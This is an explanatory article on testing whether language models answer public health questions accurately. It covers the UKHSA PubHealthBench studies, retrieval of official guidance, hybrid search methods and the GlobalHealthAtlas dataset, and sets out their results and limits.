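# Whether language models can answer public health questions safely, judged by expert consensus and evidence

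## Public health questions and how their answers are marked

Public health question answering means answering questions about the health of populations, or about the advice that public bodies issue to everyone. Examples include whether a city should add fluoride to its water, at what age breast screening should begin, and how long a child with measles must stay away from school. The field does not include diagnosing or treating individual patients. In *Healthy LLMs?*, a study from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) describe the field as covering prevention, environmental hazards, community interventions and the management of outbreaks. The British guidance they collected covers topics such as food safety, tuberculosis and radiation.

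People used to take such questions to doctors, newspapers and search engines. Many now type them into chatbots, which run on large language models. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

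*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The share was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those 65 and over. A US poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least once a month, compared with 17% in an earlier KFF poll.

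These figures cover health questions of every kind, and most of the reasons on the Pew list are personal, such as symptoms, lab results or a doctor's diagnosis. None of the eight is specifically about vaccines, outbreaks or pollution, so the number of public health questions is unknown. Even a small share could matter, because if one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly health users asked about a vaccine, that would be 300,000 people a week.

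### Rates, trade-offs and policy

A woman of 60 asks whether she should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. A good answer depends on her cholesterol, her blood pressure, her other medicines and how she feels about taking a pill every day. Her doctor can see her again after three months and stop the drug if it makes her unwell.

The question of whether a city should fluoridate its water concerns a whole population rather than one patient. An adviser has to know how common tooth decay is in that city, how far it would fall among people who mostly use fluoride toothpaste already, and how many children would develop fluorosis, a mottling of the enamel. The benefits and drawbacks fall on different people. A child who never sees a dentist may benefit a good deal, while a resident who objects to the measure drinks the same water as everyone else. The adviser also has to compare policies,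 since the same money might do more good if schools spent it on supervised toothbrushing. Researchers can tell whether fluoridation worked only by comparing the city's rates of tooth decay with those of other cities or with its own past rates.

In *Large Language Models at Population Scale* (2026), a survey of 192 papers, Tang, Wang and colleagues draw the contrast between the two fields along these lines:

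| | Clinical medicine | Public health |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it concerns | One patient | A population, community or region |
| Main aim | Diagnosis, treatment, recovery | Prevention, surveillance, preparedness, equity |
| Typical data | Health records, lab results, scans | Case counts, news reports, policies, environmental and social data |
| Typical actions | Prescription, procedure, triage | Vaccination, screening, outbreak response, allocation of resources |
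| Who is involved | Clinicians, hospitals, patients | Health departments, WHO, policymakers, communities |

A question's wording does not always show whether it is clinical or about public health. For most people, the answer to "Should I have the flu vaccine?" is a public body's recommendation for their whole age group, even though the question sounds clinical.

The size of an effect matters too, because an effect that looks trivial to one person can be large for a country. Suppose a preventive drug cuts the risk of a stroke over some period from 2 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. An advertisement could truthfully call that a 25% cut, but the absolute difference is 1 in 2,000, so doctors must treat 2,000 people to prevent one stroke. If 10 million people take the drug, however, it prevents 5,000 strokes. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" to describe how a measure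 can greatly benefit a community while offering little to each person who takes part.

Harms add up in the same way. If the drug causes a serious bleed in 1 person in 10,000, then treating 10 million people causes 1,000 bleeds, or one for every five strokes prevented. Whether the benefit justifies the harm depends on who takes the drug. Among people whose starting risk is 10 in 1,000, the same cut of a quarter prevents one stroke for every 400 people treated, and 25 strokes for every bleed. Among people who start at 1 in 1,000, it prevents one stroke for every 4,000 people treated, and only 2.5 strokes for every bleed. A panel could reasonably recommend the drug only to the high-risk group. A model that has learned mostly from clinical writing could easily tell a health department that "the benefit is tiny", which may be a fair reply to a single low-risk person but a bad one to the department.

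### From studies to official guidance

Public bodies have a fairly settled procedure for turning sums like these into advice. Reviewers begin with a systematic review, in which they fix the question in advance, search for every relevant study, discard those that fail preset criteria, and combine the results of the rest where they can.

Reviewers then rate how much confidence the result deserves. The World Health Organization (WHO) and many other bodies use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), in which reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers observe people without assigning treatments, normally starts at low. Reviewers mark the evidence down for flaws in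 how the studies were run, results that disagree, studies of the wrong population or outcome, wide margins of error, and signs that unfavourable results were not published. They can mark observational evidence up, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

An expert panel uses these ratings to weigh benefit against harm, considers cost, fairness and what people will accept, and then issues a strong or conditional recommendation. It judges the strength of the recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. Much public health evidence starts with a low certainty rating because researchers can rarely randomise something like a whole city's water supply. A panel may still make a strong recommendation if people could die while it waits for better studies. An answer can therefore repeat a recommendation correctly but still mislead by overstating the certainty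 of the evidence.

The public body then publishes the advice, and later revises or withdraws it. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the UKHSA study, points out that public health guidance is often precautionary and changes as evidence and policy change. Because of such changes, Harris and colleagues had to drop questions about documents that contained withdrawn guidance.

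The evidence, expert consensus and official guidance on a question can differ. Evidence is what the studies found. Expert consensus is the position most qualified specialists hold after weighing that evidence. Official guidance is what a public body such as WHO or UKHSA currently recommends. For example, in 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on prevention, recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties with a raised risk of heart disease. Three large trials in 2018 found little or no net benefit in people without heart disease, because of extra bleeding. The main American heart associations narrowed their advice in 2019. The Task Force revised its recommendation in 2022, when it advised people aged 60 and over not to start taking aspirin for prevention. Anyone marking an answer about aspirin in 2020 would have had to choose between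 the newest trials and a recommendation that was still in force. National agencies can also disagree with one another, which makes the choice harder.

### How a model answers, and why it can be fluently wrong

A language model learns from a very large body of text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training stores what it learns in billions of numbers called parameters. When the model answers without looking anything up, it builds the reply piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the text so far.

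This works well where the training text is plentiful and consistent, but it can also produce false sentences that read exactly like true ones. Official advice in England is that a child with measles should stay off school for four days after the rash appears. A model could write "seven days" just as fluently, because it does not check the number against the guidance as it writes. Researchers call such invented statements hallucinations.

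Public health makes this worse because agencies regularly revise their guidance and because guidance differs between institutions and countries. Harris and colleagues raise both points. A model's training text includes old and new versions, as well as American and British ones, and the model may blend them. It also lacks information published after its training ended, unless someone supplies it.

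Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way of giving a model outside information to answer from. A developer gathers trusted documents and splits them into passages. When a question arrives, a search program ranks the passages by shared keywords, closeness of meaning or both. The model then receives the top few passages with the question and an instruction to use them. Feldman and colleagues built such a system on 5,358 passages of UK government guidance. The developer can update the documents without retraining the model, which is useful in public health because advice keeps changing. But if the right passage is missing or out of date, the model relies on what it learned in training or repeats the old advice.

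### Tests, reference answers and automatic graders

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one option from a list and a program checks the choice. PubHealthBench, which Harris and colleagues built from 687 UK government documents, gives seven options per question, only one of them right, so random guessing scores about 14%. Marking is easy and unambiguous, but the options themselves give hints. Feldman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and others in which models scored 6.7% above chance on average with the question hidden.

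In a free-form test, the model is given only the question and answers in its own words. This is much closer to how the public uses chatbots, because people don't give a chatbot seven possible answers to choose from. PubHealthBench has a free-form version with 760 questions.

Both formats need a reference answer, which the test treats as correct. PubHealthBench's reference answers come from the guidance. A language model wrote two questions, with right and wrong options, from each passage that contained a recommendation, and a second model removed items that looked faulty. Human experts checked a sample of 800 questions and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, mostly because one of the "wrong" options was as good as the right one. Harris and colleagues therefore put the best score anyone could expect at about 97%. The expert check can identify badly written questions but not guidance that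 has fallen behind the evidence, because the guidance is the standard for correct answers.

Marking free-form answers requires reading each one. In one earlier British study, examiners marked ChatGPT's answers to 119 questions from a public health diploma, each answer twice. Marking by hand is hardly practical for a large benchmark, since 760 questions put to 20 models produce 15,200 answers. Researchers therefore use automatic graders, which are language models that score other models' answers against a reference answer or a list of criteria.

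What a grader looks for varies a good deal. The one that Harris and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini, saw the question, the reference answer, the model's reply and six related passages of guidance, and returned a single verdict on whether the reply was consistent with them. Feldman and colleagues had a larger model judge four things separately:

- faithfulness: the answer adds no claim or advice that is absent from the guidance;
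- completeness: it includes every key point needed to answer the question;
- factual consistency: the parts that relate to the guidance are accurate;
- clarity: it is focused and easy to follow.

The marks depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer loses marks for adding a warning that isn't in the guidance, even if the warning is true and useful. Completeness covers only the key points of the guidance, so an answer can omit an important precaution and still pass if the relevant passage omits it too.

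### Three views of a safe answer

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what would make the answers safe. The view closest to the work at UKHSA is that a model should base its answers only on official guidance retrieved from a maintained collection.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue instead in *From Knowledge to Inference* that public health requires population-level reasoning, meaning inference about rates, causes and the effects of interventions across groups of people. They say developers should train and test models in this skill, within limits set by evidence, expert consensus and safety.

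The remaining view is that answers should be marked by the harm they could do, including harm of omission (leaving out necessary advice). The closest worked example is a clinical benchmark, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), for which 29 physicians judged possible actions in 100 patient cases as beneficial or harmful. It includes a "do nothing" option to measure the harm of inaction.

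## The view that answers should be tied to official guidance

The argument for tying answers to official guidance is that a model might otherwise mix up old and new advice, or one country's advice with another's. For example, the National Health Service in England first invites women for breast screening between the ages of 50 and 53, and then every three years. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening every two years from the age of 40, but before 2024 it recommended starting at 50. A model trained on all of this could tell a woman in Leeds to go every two years from 50, which is outdated American advice and has never been the advice in England.

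The UKHSA researchers start from this problem. Harris, the lead author of their first study, explained it in a personal blog post and added that some guidance covers very rare events, such as a spill of a particular chemical. Facts about common diseases appear repeatedly in textbooks, exam papers and forums, but the instructions for that spill may exist in a single government document. A model learns best what it has read many times, so it is more likely to get the rare instructions wrong.

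Supporters of this view propose retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model bases its answers on passages retrieved from a collection that the health agency keeps up to date. Staff who doubt an answer can check it against the passage it came from. Feldman and colleagues add that an agency can run such a system on its own computers, which matters because people's questions may reveal health information.

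If the argument is right, models that answer from memory should get a fair share of the guidance wrong, and giving them the text should prevent most of those errors. The UKHSA team tested how models answered from memory in 2025 and with the text supplied in 2026.

### How the researchers built PubHealthBench

Harris and colleagues wanted a test that they could rebuild whenever the guidance changed, so they automated nearly all of the work:

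1. They collected 1,150 current guidance documents from the government's website and turned them into plain text with marked headings. For the PDFs, a model that can read images transcribed each page.
2. They split the documents at the headings into 20,488 passages. Each passage kept the headings above it, so that a paragraph on "treatment" still showed which disease it concerned.
3. A language model sorted the passages by whether they contained a public health recommendation. The researchers dropped those that did not, along with any longer than about 2,000 words, which left 7,946.
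4. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, wrote the two questions for each passage. Its instructions asked for six wrong answers that would challenge even an expert, built from details in the passage and the text around it. This produced 15,666 usable questions.
5. An earlier Llama model looked for errors and flagged about 8% of the questions, leaving 14,440.
6. The researchers removed questions about withdrawn guidance and evened out the numbers from web pages and PDFs, because the PDFs were often longer. They ended up with 8,090 questions from 687 documents, and 7,929 of these make up the main test.

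The guidance is public, so parts of it were probably in the models' training data, but no model could have memorised the answers because the questions were new.

The automatic error check was fairly rough. On a batch of early, poor questions, it would have cut the share of faulty ones only from about 16% to about 8%. The experts' review of 800 final questions was therefore the more important check. The experts reviewed the first 150 in pairs to agree on common standards, and they estimated that 5.5% of questions were faulty (margin of error 4.1% to 7.3%).

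The ceiling of about 97% follows from that estimate. A perfect model answers every sound question correctly, which gives it 94.5%. In most of the faulty questions, two options are equally good, so the model picks the listed answer about half the time, which adds another 2.75 points. The models the team tested chose the listed answer on about 60% of the faulty questions, which roughly fits this reasoning.

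For comparison, five UKHSA employees who were not public health specialists answered 600 of the questions and scored 88%. They could use a search engine but no AI tools, and were advised to spend no more than two minutes per question on average. Harris and colleagues meant this to represent a member of the public who looks something up quickly. The score may slightly overstate how well the public would do, since people who work at the agency know where its guidance is and how its documents usually read.

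### What models knew without looking anything up

In 2025 the team tested 24 models on the multiple-choice questions, without search tools or documents. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored highest on the main test, at 92.5%. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o1, also passed 90% on the smaller set of 760 questions that experts had reviewed. Most models with 5 to 15 billion parameters scored above 75%. Gemma-3-1B, which has one billion parameters, scored lowest, at 47.6%.

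These scores were higher than the argument from changing guidance would suggest, and Harris admitted expecting lower ones. About 31% of the questions came from documents that the government had revised at least in part during 2024, after many of the models had finished training. But a revision can change only a few words, and a question may concern a paragraph that stayed the same, so the scores do not show that models can correctly answer questions about advice missing from their training data.

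The differences between topics fit the point about rare events. Models did relatively badly on chemicals and toxicology, where GPT-4.5 scored 91.1%, and well on climate and health, where it scored 97.4%. They also did better on guidance written for the public, where GPT-4.5 scored 96.1%, than on guidance for clinicians. Harris and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because members of the public are probably most at risk from a chatbot's mistakes.

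More recently, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 30 medical benchmarks. Among the benchmarks that a program can mark, PubHealthBench was the easiest, with an average score of 83.1%, and MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions, was the hardest, with an average of about 24%.

The 83.1% average includes some models with only three or four billion parameters, so it is a poor measure of how well the best models do. The 21 models given the full test in 2025 averaged 80.8%, but the two teams chose different mixtures of large and small models, so the small rise doesn't measure progress. Still, picking out official British advice from seven options is clearly no longer difficult for a good model.

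### The drop when the options disappear

When Harris and colleagues took the options away from the 760 reviewed questions, every model did much worse:

| Model | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 61% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 88% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83% | 55% |
| Phi-4-14B | 87% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 19% |

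GPT-4.5 led the multiple-choice test but lost a third of its marks when the options were removed. Most of the smaller models lost more. Llama-3.1-8B scored nearly as well as GPT-4o with the options but got four in five questions wrong without them. Choosing a model for a public service by its multiple-choice score could be a bad mistake.

Part of the drop comes from the format, because a model that sees answer options can rule some out or recognise a number it could not have recalled. In an experiment by Singh and others, which Feldman and colleagues cite, removing the options lowered accuracy on medical questions by 39.4% for models and 22.3% for people. The UKHSA team did not give people the free-form questions, so there is no human score to compare with o1's 74%.

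Strict marking also accounts for some of it. The team told the automatic grader, GPT-4o-mini, to mark an answer correct only if it included every key detail and any extra detail appeared in the supplied passages. To see how much this mattered, the team had another model sort the failures by type. Extra information explained some failures, but the main problems were omitting part of the guidance or contradicting it.

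The grader seems reasonably sound for this purpose, although the researchers checked it on replies that were easier to judge than real answers, which are longer and messier. They put right and wrong options from the multiple-choice test into templates that imitated a chatbot's reply, and the grader judged more than 99% of about 10,500 such replies correctly. Three other grading models gave broadly similar verdicts on the real answers.

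The team also read some of the contradictions in o1's answers, and found that many concerned timing:

- **Scabies in a care home.** The question was how long staff should keep a close watch for new cases once everyone has finished treatment. The model's answer was four weeks. The guidance says 12 weeks from when symptoms began in the last known case, which covers two incubation cycles of the mite. A home that relaxed after four weeks could miss the next round of infections.
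- **Meningitis vaccine.** Someone who had the MenC vaccine at the age of ten or over should still have the broader MenACWY vaccine. According to o1, that person should ordinarily wait at least 12 months. The guidance allows any interval, so the wait would leave a teenager without the added protection for no reason.
- **Drug-resistant flu.** This is clinical guidance. For a patient whose flu may be resistant to the drug zanamivir, o1 recommended stopping it and switching to another antiviral. The guidance is to continue and arrange urgent testing, because several of the mutations involved also weaken oseltamivir, a common alternative.

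These errors are the best evidence for tying answers to official text. Each of o1's replies was fluent and specific, and o1 attributed them all to UKHSA, so a reader without the guidance would have had no reason to doubt them. A sentence or two from a public document would have corrected each reply.

### Finding the right passage

Giving the model that sentence is harder than it sounds, because a program has to find it first. Feldman and colleagues spent much of their study on this step. Llama had written each benchmark question from one passage, so they could check whether a search ranked that passage near the top of the 5,358 in the collection.

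The oldest method is keyword search. The researchers used two standard formulas, TF-IDF and BM25, which score a passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more, so a match on "scabies" raises the score far more than a match on "recommended". The method works well for exact names, but it can miss a passage about "immunisation" when the question says "jab".

Embedding search deals with that weakness. A model turns each passage and the question into long lists of numbers, 4,096 per list in the best system tested, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then ranks the passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. This can match "jab" with "immunisation", but it may struggle to separate passages about nearly the same thing, such as the rules for two different meningitis vaccines.

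Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the two rankings. The raw scores are on different scales, so the researchers combined the positions instead, with a formula known as weighted reciprocal rank fusion. The score of a passage *d* is

$$R(d) = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{c + r_{\text{embedding}}(d)} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \frac{1}{c + r_{\text{keyword}}(d)}$$

Here *r* is the passage's position in each ranking, and α is the weight on the embedding search. The constant *c* was 60, a value from earlier work on the method. The best system performed best with α at 0.75.

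A passage that comes 2nd in the embedding ranking and 10th in the keyword ranking scores 0.75/62 + 0.25/70, or 0.0157. A passage that comes 1st in the embedding ranking but 50th in the keyword ranking scores 0.75/61 + 0.25/110, or 0.0146. The first passage scores higher because it did fairly well in both rankings.

The constant of 60 added to every position makes this possible. Without it, first place would be worth twice as much as second, and the other passage would win by 0.755 to 0.400. With it, first and second place are worth almost the same, so a low position in the other ranking can decide which passage wins.

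The researchers tried eight embedding models, alone and in hybrids, on all 7,929 questions. These are the results for the two keyword formulas and three of the embedding models:

| Search method | Right passage ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (keyword) | 61% | 86% | 92% |
| BM25 (keyword) | 65% | 87% | 91% |
| NV-Embed-v2 alone | 76% | 96% | 98% |
| NV-Embed-v2 hybrid | 80% | 97% | 99% |
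| ModernBERT-base alone | 63% | 90% | 95% |
| ModernBERT-base hybrid | 74% | 94% | 98% |
| EmbeddingGemma alone | 27% | 55% | 69% |
| EmbeddingGemma hybrid | 63% | 88% | 93% |

Every embedding model did better in a hybrid than alone. The gain brought ModernBERT-base (150 million parameters) close to NV-Embed-v2 (eight billion), a useful result for an agency with modest computers. But an embedding model is not always worth having. EmbeddingGemma alone did far worse than BM25, a plain keyword search, and even its hybrid put the right passage first slightly less often than BM25.

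The researchers picked the best weight for each hybrid on the same questions they used to report its score, which will have raised the hybrid scores. The effect is probably small, because there was only one number to tune and there were nearly 8,000 questions.

When the right passage was longer than 700 or 800 words, the search still usually found it but ranked it much lower. A long section covers several subjects, and the list of numbers that represents it mixes them together. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini summarise the passages and searched the summaries, while still giving the answering model the full text. Searching only summaries was never the best option. Replacing only the long passages with summaries helped some systems, though the longest passages still ranked lower. Feldman and colleagues also suggest dividing guidance by topic or structure. Public bodies could perhaps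 help by publishing shorter sections.

### Multiple-choice scores with the guidance supplied

The team then gave the multiple-choice test, along with the retrieved passages, to 11 models whose weights anyone can download. The table compares each model's best score with its score in the 2025 study, where it answered without retrieved passages. The number at the end of each name is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters.

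| Model | From memory | With retrieved guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.7% | 98.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.1% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% | 97.9% |
| Phi-4-4B | 81.8% | 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Llama-3.3-70B's top score may be inflated because that model also wrote the questions, but most of the others reached 98% or 99% without that advantage. A model with four billion parameters and a good search system outscored GPT-4.5 answering without retrieved text. Only the smallest model failed to use the retrieved text properly. For all the other models, scores also varied less between topics, and the relative weakness on chemicals largely disappeared.

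Most models did best when given three to five retrieved passages. Retrieving more raised the chance of including the right one, but the extra text made their answers less accurate. Accuracy depended most on whether the right passage was retrieved at all, and improved further when it was near the top of the list. Larger models did better than smaller ones when it was lower down.

These results strongly support the view, but scores of 99% are above the 97% ceiling set by the experts' review. Even if the true share of faulty questions were at the bottom of the experts' margin of error, the ceiling would be just under 98%. The scores probably exceed it because the ceiling assumes a guess whenever two options are equally good, while a model given the source passage can choose the option that matches the wording. Some of the last few points therefore probably come from matching a question to the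 text it was written from, which would not help a member of the public.

Feldman and colleagues similarly found that accuracy was high even when the models received a single passage, although that passage was the right one at most 80% of the time. A related passage may also have contained the answer, or it may have been enough to rule out the wrong options. Because of this second possibility, the researchers warn that the multiple-choice gains may overstate what the system could do in real use.

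### What retrieval did not fix

The free-form test was designed to be harder. Each model received up to 15 passages, with a limit of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and had to pick out the relevant information and answer in its own words. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, graded the answers on faithfulness, completeness, factual consistency and clarity.

The medium and large models typically passed on completeness and clarity 88% to 97% of the time. This is encouraging because omission was one of the main faults in the 2025 answers, but the results are not directly comparable. The 2025 study used a different grader with a single verdict, and the 2026 study reports these four scores only for models with retrieval, so it is unknown how much the retrieved text improved the free-form answers.

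Faithfulness was much worse. The best model passed 64% of the time, and even the larger models passed only about half to two-thirds of the time. The other answers contained claims or advice not found in the passage the question was based on. These failures were much more common when the right passage was low on the list, apparently because the models drew on the passages above it.

Although 64% of answers passed, some of the other 36% may have contained no inventions, because the grader saw only the one passage from which Llama had written the question. Suppose a care home manager asks about the scabies surveillance period, and the search returns the right passage along with another on washing bedding. A model that replies "12 weeks" and adds the advice on bedding would fail, even though both come from UKHSA guidance. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the grader could not tell an unsupported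 addition from one supported elsewhere in the collection.

They see the extra material as a problem even when it is official. Additional advice makes an answer less precise and gives the reader more to misunderstand, and a model may combine two recommendations meant for different people. The concern is fair, but extra official advice is a less serious problem than invented advice, and the study does not separate the two. It also does not reliably measure how many answers were false, because the grader's verdicts on factual consistency agreed poorly with those of human reviewers.

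Giving the models fewer passages might raise the faithfulness score, since three to five were enough for most models on the multiple-choice test. The researchers did not try this with free-form answers.

The questions also favoured the search system. A model wrote each one from a single passage in the collection, so no question needed two passages together or lacked an answer in the collection. The model could see the passage as it wrote, so it probably often borrowed the passage's wording. A worried parent is more likely to type "spots" than "vesicular rash", and that difference in wording would hurt keyword search in particular. The collection was also small, since the team had started with 20,488 passages and a live service might have to search many more.

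Differences in national advice hardly arose in these studies, because every prompt in the 2025 study specified UK government guidance and every document in the 2026 collection was British. People seldom say which country's guidance they want, so a public chatbot would have to work out where the user lives before choosing the right documents. Any tool that relies on a single agency will also repeat that agency's position, even where other experts dispute it.

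The claim about changing guidance also remains partly untested. The rise from about 80% to 98% suggests that models will use a supplied text over a mistaken memory, at least when they choose answers from a list. But the researchers had removed withdrawn guidance, and they did not revise the collection during the study. A collection in everyday use may hold both last year's advice and this year's, worded so similarly that they rank nearly the same. Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding a second copy of the scabies passage with an older date and a different number of weeks, then counting how often each model gives the current figure.

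## The view that models need training in public health reasoning

Retrieval can supply only advice that somebody has already written. Suppose measles reaches a district, and a health officer asks a chatbot why half of the children who fell sick had been vaccinated. No guidance mentions that district, so a model that finds the standard passage on measles vaccine still has to work out what the figure means.

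Suppose 950 of the children are vaccinated, the vaccine protects 95% of them, and 90% of unprotected children fall ill. Of the 50 unvaccinated children, 45 get measles. About 48 of the vaccinated children are unprotected, and 43 of those get measles. Vaccinated children make up nearly half of the cases, even though the vaccine cut the risk from 90% to 4.5%. A doctor who sees only sick children would not see the 907 vaccinated children who stayed well.

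Yan and colleagues, most of whom work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, argue that ordinary medical question answering doesn't cover public health reasoning or the limits that evidence, consensus and safety set on it. In a summary for general readers, they say developers lack the data to teach and test models on such questions. The two earlier public health collections they list have 896 and 748 questions, while one medical collection has 2.43 million.

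Tang and colleagues reached a similar view in their survey. They found that models extract facts well from reports and social media, but struggle when the answer depends on contact between people, the season, reporting delays and measures already in force. They also point out that a false epidemic alert can mislead a whole population, while an invented statement in a clinic may harm one patient.

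The most direct evidence that clinical training is not enough is a test in which a clinically trained model with eight billion parameters averaged 7.18 out of 10 on clinical questions but only 5.25 on public health ones.

### How the researchers built GlobalHealthAtlas

The team's answer to the shortage is GlobalHealthAtlas, a collection of 280,210 questions, each with a reference answer and a short explanation. It covers 17 languages and 15 domains, from vaccination and outbreaks to tobacco, ageing and safety at work. The material came from more than 35,500 sources in WHO's online repository, and language models did most of the work:

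1. A program converted each PDF into text with its headings intact and split it into passages.
2. A language model wrote one question from a passage, in the language of the passage, and labelled its difficulty. About half of the questions are open, and the others offer four options.
3. The model answered the question from the passage alone. If the passage did not contain the answer, the model had to write "Insufficient information".
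4. The model wrote a reasoning trace, which is a short step-by-step explanation for other models to learn from.
5. A language model scored each item for quality, and the researchers kept those with at least 4.5 out of 5.
6. The researchers removed duplicates and checked the labels. Fourteen experts reviewed 14,010 items, a twentieth of the collection.

Academic questions, meant for graduate students and specialists, make up 26% of the collection. General knowledge accounts for 69% and "popular science" for 4%. The researchers used 247,599 items for training and 27,511 for testing, and kept the other 5,100 to build an automatic grader.

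The rule in step 3 is an evidence constraint, since it stops an answer from claiming more than its passage supports. The choice of WHO as the source is meant to bring in expert consensus. The quality score has no separate check for dangerous advice, so at this stage safety depends on the documents being sound. The score is a weighted average, with one formula for multiple-choice items and another for open ones:

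$$S_{\text{choice}} = 0.45Q + 0.25A + 0.20R + 0.10C$$

$$S_{\text{open}} = 0.25Q + 0.35A + 0.25R + 0.15C$$

Here *Q* is the quality of the question and its options, *A* the quality of the answer, *R* how well the passage supports both, and *C* how well the whole item fits together. Each is out of 5. An item scores zero if it falls outside public health, mixes languages or refers to a missing table.

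The cut-off is less strict than it looks. A multiple-choice item stays in the collection even if its answer gets only 3 because vague wording allows more than one reading, as long as everything else gets full marks. Its score is 5 − 0.25 × 2, or exactly 4.5. An open question with the same marks gets 4.3, but scores were supposed to be in half points, so this rounds up to 4.5.

Yan and colleagues tested the weights by having four models rank 100 items. When they moved the main weights by 0.05, an average of 85% to 88% of the top ten items stayed in the top ten. With equal weights, 70% to 75% stayed. This suggests that small errors in the weights don't matter much, though it can't show that the weights are right.

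The experts gave the items they reviewed an average score of 4.503, though all of these items had supposedly passed with a score of 4.5 or more. Unless nearly all their scores were very close to 4.5, the experts must have scored many of the items below that cut-off.

### What a model would learn from the items

The sample items the team published mostly test recall. One is about how tuberculosis spreads. Another, at the academic level, is about a common cause of diagnostic errors in primary care, and the answer is a failure to tell patients their test results. Neither requires comparing groups or working with a rate.

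The reasoning traces are also modest. The instructions set a minimum of 60 words at the academic level and 30 at the popular level. The model that writes the trace already has the answer and must not contradict it, so the trace is a justification written afterwards. A sound justification can still be useful for training.

At least one is not. The question asks for the most cost-effective way to help people stop smoking. The models GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking both chose brief advice from a doctor, because it costs little and reaches many smokers. The reference answer is nicotine replacement therapy. According to the trace, this is the most cost-effective option because it raises quit rates by 7%, compared with 3% for brief advice.

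That reasoning is wrong because a treatment with a larger effect can be worse value for money. Suppose advice costs $5 per smoker and a course of patches costs $150. If 3 in 100 smokers quit after advice and 7 in 100 quit with patches, advice costs about $167 per quitter and patches cost about $2,140. A health department with a fixed budget would get many more quitters from the advice.

The models gave the better argument on this item, which Yan and colleagues present as a model failure. The models' recorded reasoning also shows that the question referred to "the text", although no text came with it. The question-writing instructions explicitly banned such references. A couple of bad items, including one with an outdated salt limit, prove little about a collection of this size. Still, a model trained on this explanation would learn a mistake in population-level reasoning, the skill the collection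 should teach.

### Whether clinical training leaves a gap

Much of the clinical model's 1.9-point drop, from 7.18 to 5.25, probably comes from the questions or the marking rather than its clinical training. Yan and colleagues also tested six general models before giving them any public health training, and all six scored 0.8 to 1.6 points higher on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, than on GlobalHealthAtlas. The comparison is rough because clinical question sets differ in difficulty.

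The clinical model may also have been weak. Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size from Alibaba with no special training, scored 5.93 on GlobalHealthAtlas in one of the team's tests and 6.49 in another, both well above the clinical model's 5.25. A fairer experiment would give one copy of a model clinical training and another copy public health training, then test both on the same questions.

The team trained a public health model, Public-Model, by continuing the training of Qwen3-8B on GlobalHealthAtlas. It did about as well as the clinical model on clinical questions. This should reassure anyone who worries that public health training would damage a model's clinical knowledge. It fits less well with the idea that the two fields need separate training, because Public-Model should then have lagged on the clinical questions. Qwen3-8B's original training data probably already included plenty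 of medical text.

### Model scores and the difficulty levels

For the main ranking, 19 models answered the test questions, and the automatic grader marked each answer on six criteria and averaged the marks. These are some of the results, out of 10:

| Model | Overall | Academic | General | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 7.33 | 8.11 | 7.02 | 7.53 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.93 | 7.63 | 6.66 | 7.00 |
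| Public-Model | 6.62 | 7.60 | 6.23 | 6.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.37 | 6.90 | 6.16 | 6.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.28 | 6.50 | 6.19 | 6.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.93 | 6.65 | 5.65 | 6.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.46 | 6.26 | 5.15 | 5.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.26 | 5.98 | 4.98 | 5.42 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.63 | 4.00 | 3.44 | 4.77 |

Third place is impressive for a model as small as Public-Model, but the ranking has some odd features. Qwen3-32B ranked below Qwen3-8B, which is a quarter of its size, and GPT-5 mini ranked below a Llama model with three billion parameters, which scored 5.28. One reason is that the grader gives zero for reasoning when a model shows none, which penalises models whose makers hide it. This is only part of the explanation, because full marks for reasoning would have raised GPT-5 mini only to about 5.3. The models also date from early 2026 or before, so the ranking doesn't show which models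 are best now.

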